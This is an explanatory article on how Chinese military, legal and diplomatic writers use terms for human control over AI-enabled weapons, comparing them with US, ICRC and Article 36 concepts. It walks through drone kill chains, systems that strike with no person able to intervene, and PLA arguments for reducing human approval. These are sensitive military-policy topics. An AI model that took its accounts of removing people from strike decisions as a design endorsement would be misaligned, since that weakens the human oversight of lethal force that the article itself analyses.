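# Chinese terms and concepts for human control over AI-enabled weapons

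## The English-language concepts and the Chinese texts that take them up

Human control over AI-enabled weapons means the role people keep in choosing targets, launching attacks and calling them off when software can do some or all of that work. Chinese military, legal and diplomatic writers discuss it using a few terms, mainly human in the loop (人在回路), human-machine collaboration (人机协同) and meaningful human control (有意义的人类控制). "Human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" came from English, and English speakers had not agreed on what they meant before the terms were translated.

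Much of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. China and the other parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, for most of that time in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose chair now circulates successive drafts of a possible agreement, the "rolling text". In 2019 the group affirmed eleven guiding principles, including one that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But the group conceded that states still had to clarify what type and degree of human involvement they wanted, as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues recount in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of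 the Red Cross (ICRC).

### One drone strike, step by step

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to attack vehicles behind an enemy's front line. The attack follows what soldiers call the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American officers usually count six steps. The drone's cameras and software find an object that could be a vehicle, fix its position and track it as it moves. In the targeting step, a person or a program judges whether the object is a lawful target, weighs the danger to anyone nearby and picks a weapon. The drone then engages the target by firing a missile or, if the drone is itself the warhead, by diving into it. Finally, somebody assesses the damage and decides whether to strike again.

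The "loop" is this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system can complete a given step, such as firing. The drone may find and track the vehicle unaided and even recommend a shot, but it cannot fire the missile until the operator approves. With a human on the loop, the drone does everything from search to impact by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can step in, perhaps because the designers built no abort command or because jamming has cut the radio link.

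A quick way to tell these apart is to ask what happens if the operator falls asleep. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by a related scheme, but its terms match these only roughly. A July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches the two sets of terms and is the source for the weapons in the table.

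| Place of the person | If the operator falls asleep | Nearest Pentagon category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Nothing fires | Semi-autonomous | Altius drone, as its maker's chief executive described its use in 2023 |
| On the loop | The attack goes ahead, though an alert operator could have stopped it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Altius drone, as its maker markets it |
| Out of the loop | The attack goes ahead, and an alert operator could not have stopped it | Autonomous, without supervision | Russia's V2U munition, by Ukrainian intelligence's account |

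The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, appears twice because it can operate either way. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. A photograph of a weapon or a list of its functions is therefore not enough to determine the human's role, which depends just as much on the weapon's settings and its users' orders.

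The loop terms also mean little unless the writer specifies which step of an attack they describe. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could continue to impact after losing the signal. People were thus in the loop for the choice of target but not for the last stretch of flight. The Pentagon likewise classifies a "fire and forget" missile, which nobody can recall after launch, as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target and the crew's procedures make it likely that the missile will encounter no other targets.

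That condition may no longer be met once the weapon is in flight. The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, because a commander approved the target group but the drones would be deciding which tanks had belonged to it.

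Software may also make decisions long before a drone takes off. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the AI-enabled kill chain should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, because programs now merge sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike. On that view, an operator who approves the last step may be approving the result of a process that nobody else has reviewed.

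### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on the harm weapons do, launched the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group used it to demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack to judge it and answer for it. Much of the phrase's appeal comes from cases where an operator is in the loop by any definition but approves every box the software draws, one every few seconds.

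The fullest early account is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for CCW delegates by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36. It starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes use the word "meaningful" mainly to signal that governments still have to define how much control is necessary.

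They do give the elements. Applied to the drone, the operator should understand how it works, which requires it to be predictable and reliable and its actions to be explainable. She needs accurate information about the place, the people in it and the result her commander wants. She must be able to act while that information is still current, and there must be some way to intervene in time. Finally, identifiable people must answer for what happens, from the person who launched the drone to the organisation that built and fielded it. These requirements apply to design and training before the strike and to investigation after it.

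For very fast systems, Roff and Moyes accept that the timely intervention may come from another machine or process, and they allow "timely" to range from picoseconds to days. Meaningful human control therefore does not always require a person who can abort the attack. A weapon might satisfy it with nobody watching at the moment of impact, if the people who launched it knew the area and the weapon well enough and had confined it tightly. Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee meaningful human control, so 人在回路 (human in the loop) and 有意义的人类控制 (meaningful human control) should not be read as two names for the same thing.

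The standard is strict about the unit of control. Article 36 asks for control over individual attacks, and Roff and Moyes tie this to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three IHL rules apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Precautions require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that humans must make these judgements for each attack, at the tactical level, so a general's approval of the whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human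 order.

Roff and Moyes admit that this inference has a weakness, because the law does not fix how large an area or how long a time one "attack" may cover. An army that wants more autonomy can interpret the word so broadly that a weapon searching for targets across a whole district for a day counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes see this as a reason to write human control into the rules, since a promise only to obey the law can come to require less as its terms are interpreted more broadly.

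The second argument concerns human dignity and does not depend on how well the machine performs. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that no machine should hold the power of life and death over people. If a weapon kills someone because sensor readings matched a profile, no human has considered whether that person should die. Critics reply that the same is true of deaths from artillery shells and mines, and that a more accurate machine might save lives. This reply is stronger against the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading than against the view that people should still make the decision to kill. The distinction between the legal and dignity arguments matters when reading Chinese texts, because a writer who accepts only the legal argument can stop demanding human control once machines obey the law better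 than soldiers do.

### The ICRC's definition and the American formula

In its 2020 study with SIPRI, the ICRC, the guardian of IHL, describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and attack targets without human intervention". Its formal position of 2021 refers to applying force to targets rather than attacking them, but the substance is the same. The central feature is that a person activates the weapon, but something in its surroundings, such as a heat source or a radar signal, triggers the strike. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the user does not know at activation exactly which target the weapon will hit, or when or where. By this definition, Israel's Harpy, an early-1990s drone that searches for enemy radars and dives on them, is an autonomous weapon even without modern AI.

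Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy for this uncertainty. Commanders can limit the weapon's target types, area of operation and duration of use. They can control the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also have people supervise it and step in. Boulanin and colleagues write that the law requires users to have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack, and that human supervision is only one way to get it. They add that ethics may require more than the law does for weapons that target people.

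The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is similar to the ICRC's. Once activated, the weapon can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Both definitions include weapons with a human on the loop, who can interrupt the weapon, because the weapon still selects the target. But the United States avoids the word "control" when it describes people's obligations. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon adopted this wording in 2012 and kept it when it reissued the directive on 25 January 2023.

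There is no agreed definition of which levels of human judgement are appropriate, and the US government intends this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every case. Flexibility matters when, for example, a ship under fire from a dozen missiles has seconds to respond and could be sunk if a sailor had to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that the reissued directive missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity of the old one. The term's flexibility also makes it hard for outsiders to show that anyone has broken the standard.

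Some American lawyers interpret the formula as setting specific requirements. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, takes it to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. The Department of Defense is less categorical. Its directive requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off, but its definition of autonomous weapons includes some that operators cannot override in action, and it does not ban them. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming objects. Allies use different wording. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, lists three policy formulas among Australia's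 partners, all based on the same body of law.

The American wording may already be changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so anyone quoting the 2023 text should check whether it has been replaced. Five days later, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify what the phrase requires. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft calls for human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, manual control as a fail-safe and records of how it selected its targets. These requirements would bring the American phrase much closer to the elements of meaningful human control. Congress had not yet passed the bill when Liang wrote.

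### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese officers use these English terms within their own theory of intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the form of war the Chinese military expects AI to bring about. According to this theory, armies first mechanised with tanks and aircraft, then "informatized" with sensors and networks, and are now entering a stage in which software helps to perceive, decide and act. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as on the horizon, and the Communist Party's 2022 congress report called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The theory has conflicting implications for human control. It holds that commanders will have better information, and so better judgement, but it also emphasises speed, and a faster enemy may act while a person is still approving a step.

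### How much weight a Chinese text carries

Papers and statements issued in the government's name have the highest authority. These include defence white papers and the Foreign Ministry's position papers and United Nations submissions. Answers by Defence Ministry spokespeople rank a little lower. All these texts prove what Beijing is willing to have other governments quote back to it, but not what a Chinese drone crew must do. The Foreign Ministry does not command the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, and diplomats write for a negotiation in which loose wording can be useful.

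In 2020 the PLA's National Defence University published a revised edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the best-known PLA textbook. Such textbooks are good evidence of settled thinking because they show what a leading military school chooses to teach officers, but they do not bind the forces. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission issued a trial outline on joint operations that is binding, but kept the text secret. No Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is publicly known.

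The *PLA Daily* (解放军报) is the Commission's own newspaper. Its unsigned editorials give the leadership's view, but most of its writing on AI and command appears on the theory pages, in signed essays by officers and academics. Foreign analysts constantly quote the paper, often as "the PLA says", which is usually too strong. A single signed essay shows only that editors found it politically acceptable, and another may contradict it a month later. A phrase that different authors repeat for years probably reflects a common view.

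Military scholars who write in journals or speak at conferences have even less authority, including those of high rank. They often know what the PLA is building, and some advise the people who decide, but readers abroad can seldom tell whether they are revealing official thinking or giving their own views. Scholars at civilian law schools are the furthest removed from military command. Their articles are the best evidence of how Chinese jurists understand a borrowed term such as 有意义的人类控制, but very weak evidence of what the PLA does.

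More authoritative texts tend to be less detailed. Government papers are short and general, while the essays and law articles specify who should operate which controls. A claim that China requires something needs a government text to support it. Textbooks and a long run of *PLA Daily* essays can support a claim about how the PLA thinks, while a single article supports only a claim about what its writer thinks.

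## Human in the loop (人在回路) and its variants

The phrase 人在回路 combines 人 (a person), 在 (in or at) and 回路 (a loop). 回路 literally means a path that returns, and Chinese engineers use it for an electrical circuit or a feedback loop. The other word for "loop", 环, means a ring, and engineers use it in 闭环 (a closed loop). With either word, an added character shows where the person is, with 中 meaning in the loop, 上 on it and 外 outside it. The bare phrase 人在回路 normally means "in the loop", but because it lacks such a character, writers can stretch it to cover almost any human involvement.

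### The guidance loop and the decision to fire

In human-in-the-loop guidance, a missile might send the picture from its nose camera over a data link to a weapons officer, who shifts the aim point. The missile changes course, which changes the picture, and the officer corrects again. Engineers use the term because the officer is part of this feedback loop, and they are concerned with signal delay, bandwidth and the quality of the officer's display. A human-in-the-loop simulation (人在回路仿真) may involve no weapon, only a pilot in a mock cockpit flying a simulated aircraft.

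Guiding a missile is separate from authorising the use of force. A weapons officer may steer a missile towards a bridge that headquarters chose, with no power to pick another target. A commander who orders the launch of a fire-and-forget missile authorises force but takes no part in the guidance. A Chinese technical paper about a 人在回路 missile is therefore evidence of how the missile is guided, but provides little evidence of who may decide to use it.

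Chinese military engineers used the loop terms early. In a 2017 article in The Strategy Bridge, *The Human Factor in the “Unmanned” Systems of the People's Liberation Army*, Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology, reported that PLA authors distinguished "in" from "on" the loop. Her two examples, both from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), are a 2010 journal article on autonomous control for drones and a 2016 patent for a method that lets one operator control several drones. The patent's title describes the control as 混合主动, "mixed-initiative", meaning that the person and the machine can each take the lead. Kania explains "on the loop" as supervisory control, an engineering term for setting goals and watching a machine pursue them. The patent addresses how many aircraft one person can handle, but not who may order a strike.

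The phrase is used even more loosely outside engineering. One page of the *PLA Daily* of 21 July 2021 carries two signed essays that use it, or something close to it, for different purposes. Dong Ming, who writes about logistics, wants AI to support supply decisions and proposes a "人在回路 human-machine command module". This loop is for supplying fuel and ammunition, and nobody in it authorises attacks. Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong, writing about drones and defences against them, call unmanned combat still rather primitive and predict that as it becomes more intelligent, people's work in the combat loop (人在作战回路的工作) will "shrink greatly". A foreign analyst could cite the same page as proof either that the PLA wants people in the loop or that it expects to need fewer of them. But Dong is proposing a system, Yang and Gao are making a forecast, and none of them is stating a rule.

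### How the American scheme reached Chinese readers

Chinese readers learned the policy sense of the terms partly from an American book, *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Zhu Qichao, who directed a strategy research institute at NUDT, and Long Kun, then a master's student there, translated it with Wang Shu. Zhu and Long also reviewed the book for a Chinese journal of international strategy. Their review, *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war", 2019), gives the clearest Chinese definitions of the three positions.

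Zhu and Long define the loop as the American fighter pilot John Boyd's OODA cycle (observe, orient, decide, act). They use the same three categories as English: a person is in the loop (回路之中) of a semi-autonomous system, which stops and waits for that person to authorise the next step; on the loop (回路之上) of a supervised system; and outside the loop (回路之外) of a fully autonomous one. Following Scharre, they give precision-guided weapons as an example of the first category, the American Aegis ship-defence system of the second, and Israel's Harpy drone of the third.

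These categories match the Pentagon's almost exactly, which is unsurprising given who wrote the book. A Chinese military scholar's use of the same three terms as an American official shows that the Chinese side read and translated the American scheme, but not that the two governments would draw the line in the same place.

Zhu and Long translate Boyd's "orient" as 判断, the ordinary Chinese word for judging or judgement. They write that a supervised weapon can by itself "observe, judge, decide and act". Later in the review they use the same word for the "human judgement" that Scharre wants to preserve in war. American policy reserves "judgment" for people, so a Chinese sentence that applies 判断 to a machine can sound more radical in English than its author intended. It may mean only that the software classified what its sensors detected.

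The review is also inconsistent about what counts as an autonomous weapon (自主武器). Zhu and Long first define it as a weapon that searches for targets, decides which to strike and strikes them on its own. They then divide autonomous weapons into semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous ones. A semi-autonomous weapon has to wait for a person, so it does not meet their own definition. Readers who learned the term from this review could describe a weapon as autonomous and also as having a person in the loop.

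Zhu and Long, both military scholars, call the American loop scheme simple and clear and raise no objection to it in principle. Their criticisms of the book are mostly political. They object to Scharre's phrase "rogue states", to his use of the Japanese name for the Diaoyu Islands and to his criticism of China and Russia. They also find his treatment of arms control thin, because he lists four options without developing them. They agree with the book on human control and stress the point further, writing that the law of war binds people, so giving machines full power over life and death would free warfare from that law's restraint.

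### "Outside the loop" with a hand on the controls

On 17 March 2022 *PLA Daily* published an essay by Yan Ke, Yang Kuo and Shi Tongbo entitled 人在环外：智能化指挥决策系统发展趋势 (literally "Person outside the loop: the development trend of intelligentized command and decision systems"). CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy, summarised the essay in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) and translated 人在环外 as "Human-on-the-Loop".

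The English translation fits the essay's content better than the literal title would, because the system that Yan and colleagues describe has a human "on the loop" in the usual English sense: commanders can still intervene to change its direction, targets or speed. However, 外 means "outside", and Zhu and Long use it for weapons that run with nobody supervising. Yan and colleagues may have pictured the commander as standing outside the machine's cycle. A reader who saw only a machine translation of the title could wrongly conclude that the PLA's newspaper had endorsed weapons nobody can stop.

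Sources also differ on what "in" means. Zhu and Long use it to mean that the machine must halt and wait. In CNA's account of the 2022 essay, human in the loop is a stage at which people and computers interact a great deal and computers have taken over some of the work of command, but the machine isn't required to halt before firing.

| Chinese wording | Literal sense | Where it appears | What the person can do |
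|---|---|---|---|
| 人在回路 | Person at the loop | Dong Ming in *PLA Daily*, 2021 | Runs logistics with AI support |
| 回路之中 | Inside the loop | Zhu and Long | Must authorise the next step |
| 回路之上 | On the loop | Zhu and Long | Watches and can step in |
| 回路之外 | Outside the loop | Zhu and Long | Nothing, once the system is running |
| 人在环外 | Outside the ring | Yan and colleagues, by CNA's summary | Can change direction, targets or speed |

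These few texts are enough to show that Chinese authors do not use the terms uniformly. The preposition matters less than whether the author gives the person the power to approve an action, the power to veto it, or neither.

### Is human on the loop the trend?

Yan and colleagues argue that command systems, the software that helps headquarters understand a battle and assign forces, currently keep the human in the loop, with people and computers sharing the work. They predict that as AI improves, computers will do more of this work and do it more reliably. They expect people will then trust computers to make sound decisions and give up direct control, while keeping the option to step in. They also call for better displays, voice commands and eventually brain-machine interfaces, because commanders need to understand what the system is showing them whether or not they are in the loop.

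A command system directs many weapons, so moving its human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" has wide effects. If software assigns targets to twenty launchers and the commander only watches, no one at headquarters has approved any particular assignment, even if each launch crew still has to press a button.

The forecast depends most on reliability, and other Chinese writers were less confident about it. Five weeks later, CNA's issue of 21 April 2022 reported that writers in *PLA Daily* were still discussing how to evaluate intelligent command systems, and wanted tests to include the actual parameters of command. A writer in the *PLA Daily* of 7 May 2020 had warned that AI was not yet robust or predictable enough, that algorithms remained vulnerable to poisoned data, and that several AI systems on one battlefield might conflict. Such doubts were common. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*,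 a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the obstacles Chinese defence experts see. AI has improved a great deal since those articles appeared, which makes the forecast by Yan and colleagues more plausible. But enemies also get better at deceiving AI systems, and peacetime tests cannot fully reproduce their efforts.

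People may not trust a machine to the right degree even when it is reliable. Zhu and Long retell two of Scharre's cases. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Iraq mistook a friendly Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, which Scharre attributes to too much faith in the automation. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes trusted their automation too little, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Trust did not follow reliability in either case, contrary to what Yan and colleagues expect. An army that moves its people to the edge of the loop because they have come to trust the machine may be repeating the Patriot crew's error on a larger scale.

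Other Chinese writers give reasons for more autonomy that do not appear in CNA's summary of the essay. The most familiar is speed. According to the *PLA Daily* of 18 May 2021, the OODA cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, in Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike targets had brought it close to real time. These figures are weak support for taking people out of the approval step, because people were still approving strikes while better sensors, networks and guided weapons made the cycle more than four hundred times shorter between 1991 and 2003. A drone that carries both a camera and a missile saves time mainly because one crew can see the target and fire.

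Speed is a much better argument in missile defence than in the command systems Yan and colleagues were writing about. Zhu and Long accept that when many missiles arrive at once, people may be too slow and a supervised autonomous system becomes necessary. But the lack of time also undermines the supervision, because an officer who has no time to approve a shot will seldom have time to veto it. She can still stop the next salvo, or switch the system off after it has fired at the wrong aircraft. A headquarters choosing where to send a brigade over the next six hours rarely has so little time.

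The volume of data is a real problem for commanders. The same May 2021 article in *PLA Daily* describes decisions that rest on a commander's experience alone as "dull and slow" when sensors are everywhere. This shows that people need software to sort what the sensors collect, but not that software should also decide. An article in *PLA Daily* on 18 March 2021 also starts from the volume of data, and predicts that AI will find candidate targets and that human thinking and experience will then help pick out the enemy's command core and other key targets. The danger is that the human sees only the candidates the software has selected.

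The number of platforms per operator also matters. Zhu and Long note that a single remotely controlled Predator needs dozens of people to fly it and analyse its data, whereas the NUDT patent aimed to let one person control several aircraft. If each drone needs thirty seconds of its operator's attention every five minutes, one operator can handle at most ten. This limit is a strong reason to let drones fly and search by themselves, but a weaker reason to let them fire by themselves, because the number of approvals depends on how many targets they find. Ten drones over a quiet coast may find none all day. The case for letting them fire by themselves becomes strong again when a swarm reaches its targets all at once.

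Zhu and Long give another military reason for autonomy. A remotely controlled weapon becomes useless when the enemy jams its link, while an autonomous one can keep operating. This reason creates the greatest difficulty for the 2022 forecast, in which Yan and colleagues describe a trend toward supervision. A supervisor needs the link as much as an operator does, so if jamming is the reason for giving up human in the loop, it is equally a reason for giving up human on the loop. On a battlefield with heavy jamming, supervision could turn out to be a temporary stage, unless commanders order their weapons to break off when they lose contact.

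### Other voices in the same newspaper

Twelve days after the forecast, *PLA Daily* ran a signed essay with a different emphasis. Xiao Xingfu of the PLA Naval Research Academy argued, as CNA reports in the same issue, that people will keep a fundamental role however common and autonomous unmanned systems become. People would plan the mission, decide when and how to use the machines, redirect them as the situation changes, and judge the results afterwards. Xiao also wants people to write algorithms that keep the machines within the law of war, to monitor how the machines perform, and to be able to intervene.

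Both essays keep a person watching who can step in, and neither asks for human approval of every shot. They differ in how long they expect people to be needed. One of Xiao's reasons is that people must redirect the machines because autonomy is still limited, and this reason weakens as the technology improves. The legal reason does not expire in the same way, though part of the human work it requires is done by engineers writing the software, long before any particular attack.

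The *PLA Daily* essays also do not move steadily from "in" to "on" the loop over the years. A May 2020 essay already listed the weakening or complete disappearance of human supervision, from the tactical to the strategic level, as a risk of military AI. It warned that faster machines would leave the other side less time to respond and make striking first more tempting. CNA's issue of 16 June 2022 described one article that foresaw self-organising human-machine systems and another that reported Xi Jinping's view that people, not machines, are decisive. A *PLA Daily* essay of 20 April 2023 on manned and unmanned formations still called the autonomy of current unmanned platforms low.

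More recently, PLA writers have taken up the subject by studying other countries' wars. *PLA Watch #18* (April 2026), an Asia Society newsletter on the Chinese military, noted a rise in PLA commentary on how the United States uses AI in wartime. Such commentary shows what PLA authors think is worth studying, though it may reveal little about their own army's practice.

### "The platform is unmanned, the system is manned"

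A common Chinese saying about drones is 平台无人，系统有人 ("the platform is unmanned, the system is manned"). It contrasts 无人 (unmanned, literally "without people") with 有人 (manned, literally "with people"), and Xiao's title uses the same pair. CNA translates the title as "Pay Attention to the Role of Humans in Unmanned Operations", but the Chinese title refers to building up the "manned" side of unmanned combat. The essay accordingly discusses training courses and incentives to keep skilled operators in the service.

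The saying accurately describes drone units. The Strategy Bridge article notes that large drones often need more people than a piloted aircraft does. Its examples from the PLA include Ju Xiaocheng, a master sergeant famous for his launches, who had trained an estimated 80 per cent of the force's drone specialists, and Li Hao, a former fighter pilot who flew an armed GJ-1 drone in its first live-fire strike in a joint exercise in 2014. Americans have made the same point. Scharre (2015) objected to the word "unmanned" in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, and Kania credits him with the alternative "uninhabited", which means only that nobody is on board.

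The saying refers to everyone who staffs the system, but the loop terms describe what one person can do at a given moment. Most of the people in a manned system are not in the loop for a strike. The sergeant who launches the drone, the mechanic who repairs it and the analyst who studies its pictures the next day are all necessary, but the drone can fire without any of them deciding that it should. Li Hao was in the loop if the weapon could not fire until he acted.

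PLA writers sometimes go further and treat the weapon itself as containing a human role. A writer in the *PLA Daily* of 4 July 2019 argued that intelligent weapons do not reduce the role of people, because part of the human function has been "transferred" into the weapon, which extends the brain as older weapons extended the arm. This is partly right, since a programmer who defines what a radar vehicle looks like shapes every later attack on one. But she made a decision about a category, perhaps years earlier, and can't notice that a particular vehicle is parked beside a clinic. If her work counted as having a human in the loop, every weapon with software would qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish among them.

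The Harpy is a manned system in that a crew transports it, launches it and chooses where it will search. Zhu and Long still class the drone as fully autonomous because nobody approves its target. China has a similar drone, the ASN-301, which The Strategy Bridge article describes as a reverse-engineered Harpy. If it works as the original does, its crew can truthfully repeat the saying even though they have no part in choosing the target.

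The saying is more useful for assigning responsibility, since it reminds readers that somebody built, launched and commanded the machine. Investigators can hold those people to account after a strike, but that doesn't mean anyone was able to prevent it. It also matters where the people are. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida, 2020), a Japanese study of PLA writing on AI, finds an expectation in that writing that drones will do the fighting at the front while people withdraw to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns. A system can therefore remain fully manned while its people move further from the individual attack.

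### Approving an area but not each target

An officer in a fighter that flies with four armed drones might draw a square on her map, ten kilometres on each side, name mobile air-defence launchers as the target and approve a forty-minute search. The drones may attack any launcher they find there. The April 2023 essay in *PLA Daily* calls for a similar arrangement, in which unmanned platforms carry out a manned platform's orders "relatively autonomously" within a set starting point, end point and limits on what happens between them. The essay does not say whether those limits include a pause before firing, and the classification of the arrangement depends on that pause.

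*PLA Daily*'s March 2021 essay on precision strikes divides them into four steps: finding and identifying the target, tracking it, striking it, and assessing the result. The officer acted before any of these steps. At 10:17, one drone identified a launcher, tracked it for a few seconds and fired. By Zhu and Long's definition, she was in the loop for the search, because it could not begin without her, but not for the strike, because the drone did not pause for her input. If she had live video and an abort button, she was on the loop. If jamming had cut the link at 10:15, she was out of the loop by 10:17, even though nobody had changed an order or a setting.

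When she approves the square, she is sometimes choosing the target in advance. If scouts have just seen a single battery on an empty plateau, approving the square amounts to approving the battery. But if the square covers a town with several hundred trucks, the software selects the target, and her approval covers whatever it classifies as a launcher. The order looks the same in both cases. Her share in the decision depends on how many things inside the square the drones could identify as a launcher, and that number changes as vehicles come and go during the forty minutes.

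Small changes to the design would change the officer's role. The drone could send her a picture and wait for approval, which would put her in the loop for every launcher but take longer and require a working link. It could instead announce the strike and give her ten seconds to refuse. This would make her a human on the loop, though her supervision would be rather thin if all four drones found something at once. The designers must also decide whether the drones break off or continue when they lose contact. Jamming would end the attack if they break off, but would leave them attacking unsupervised if they continue. An officer could describe either version as 人在回路, since no drone would have begun its search without her.

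## Human-machine collaboration (人机协同) and related terms

In human-machine collaboration (人机协同), as Chinese military writers use the term, people and machines share a task and each does the part it does better. The officer who draws a square on her map for four drones is taking part in it. Officers have long used 协同 for coordination between units, such as artillery firing in time with an infantry advance. Applying it to people and machines also requires a judgment about what each does well. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defence University, one of the writers covered in Iida's 2020 study, credits the human brain with creativity, flexibility and initiative, and machines with speed, precision and stamina. Li therefore leaves high-level decisions to people, because they call for artistry, and the processing of large amounts of data to machines.

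Human-machine interaction (人机交互), one of several terms easily confused with collaboration, is any exchange between a person and a system. *有人/无人机智能协同* (Lü Jinhu, Ran Maopeng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the use of AI in joint missions of crewed aircraft and drones. It treats interaction as one of the technologies that collaboration needs, and its examples are displays, voice commands, gestures and eye tracking. Chinese diplomats use "human-machine interaction" in a much wider sense.

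Human-machine integration (人机融合), sometimes translated as "fusion", merges human and machine reasoning in one process. Xu Chunlei and colleagues, whom Iida also covers, describe today's command software as a tool outside the commander's brain and expect a future "command brain" to extend the commander's own brain. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 Chinese review, argues that fusion makes it clearer who is accountable because people can trace how the system reached a decision. That seems optimistic unless the system records which parts of the reasoning came from the person, which becomes harder as the two merge more closely.

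Manned-unmanned teaming (有人/无人协同) applies to vehicles and aircraft. In a 2023 PLA Daily article, Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the National Defence University describe formations in which crewed and uncrewed platforms exchange information directly and the crewed platform plans for and controls the whole group.

| Term | What it describes | In the officer's mission |
|---|---|---|
| 人机交互 (interaction) | An exchange between a person and a system | She draws the square on a touchscreen |
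| 人机协同 (collaboration) | A division of work between people and machines | She decides where to search and the drones search |
| 人机融合 (integration) | Human and machine reasoning in one process | Software ranks possible launchers and learns from her corrections |
| 有人/无人协同 (manned-unmanned teaming) | Crewed and uncrewed platforms in one formation | Her fighter flies with four drones |

Zhao and Lü Cong's definition mentions control, but a crewed aircraft can control a formation's plan without anyone on board approving each shot.

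In Chinese databases, a search for 人机协同 also finds 无人机协同, because the word for drone, 无人机, ends in the characters 人机. 无人机协同 means drones coordinating with one another, possibly with no person involved.

Chinese government papers do little to clarify the military meaning of 人机协同. Vogl (2025) points out in *Human enhancement with Chinese characteristics* that China's 2019 defence white paper does not address human-machine cooperation. The State Council's 2017 AI plan mentions 人机协同, but as a technology for China to develop, according to Lü Jinhu and colleagues.

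### Qian Xuesen and "people in the lead"

Chinese scientists argued for combining people and machines (人机结合) well before the current interest in AI. They usually credit the idea to Qian Xuesen, who did early work on China's strategic weapons and on cybernetics, the science of control and feedback. Dai Ruwei (2004), in *人-机结合的智能科学和智能工程*, traces it to two attempts to build intelligent computers, Japan's fifth-generation project and a Chinese programme. Both changed researchers' thinking about automation, and Qian concluded that researchers should study systems that combine people and machines.

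In 1990 Qian, Dai and Yu Jingyuan published a method called metasynthesis (综合集成) for "open complex giant systems", such as a national economy. It later became a kind of computer-supported expert workshop. *综合集成研讨厅体系及应用研究*, which applies the method to river basins, describes its core as combining a group of experts with computers and with statistics and other information. The experts begin with judgements from experience, and the group works towards a quantitative answer. Wang Danli, Zheng Nan and Liu Chenglin (2021) report in *综合集成研讨厅体系起源、发展现状与趋势* that researchers used the method to study price subsidies and wages, and that Hu Xiaofeng and others at the National Defence University adapted it for military strategic decisions.

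Dai (2011), in *社会智能科学的形成和发展*, describes Qian's method as 以人为主，人-机结合, "people in the lead, people and machines combined". This is easy to arrange in a workshop, where the experts choose the question and, if they dislike the computer's answer, can change the model and run it again the next week. They don't need the power to stop a weapon, and the method doesn't cover who may authorise a strike or how long that person has to call it off. A writer who applies the phrase to a drone strike has to add both.

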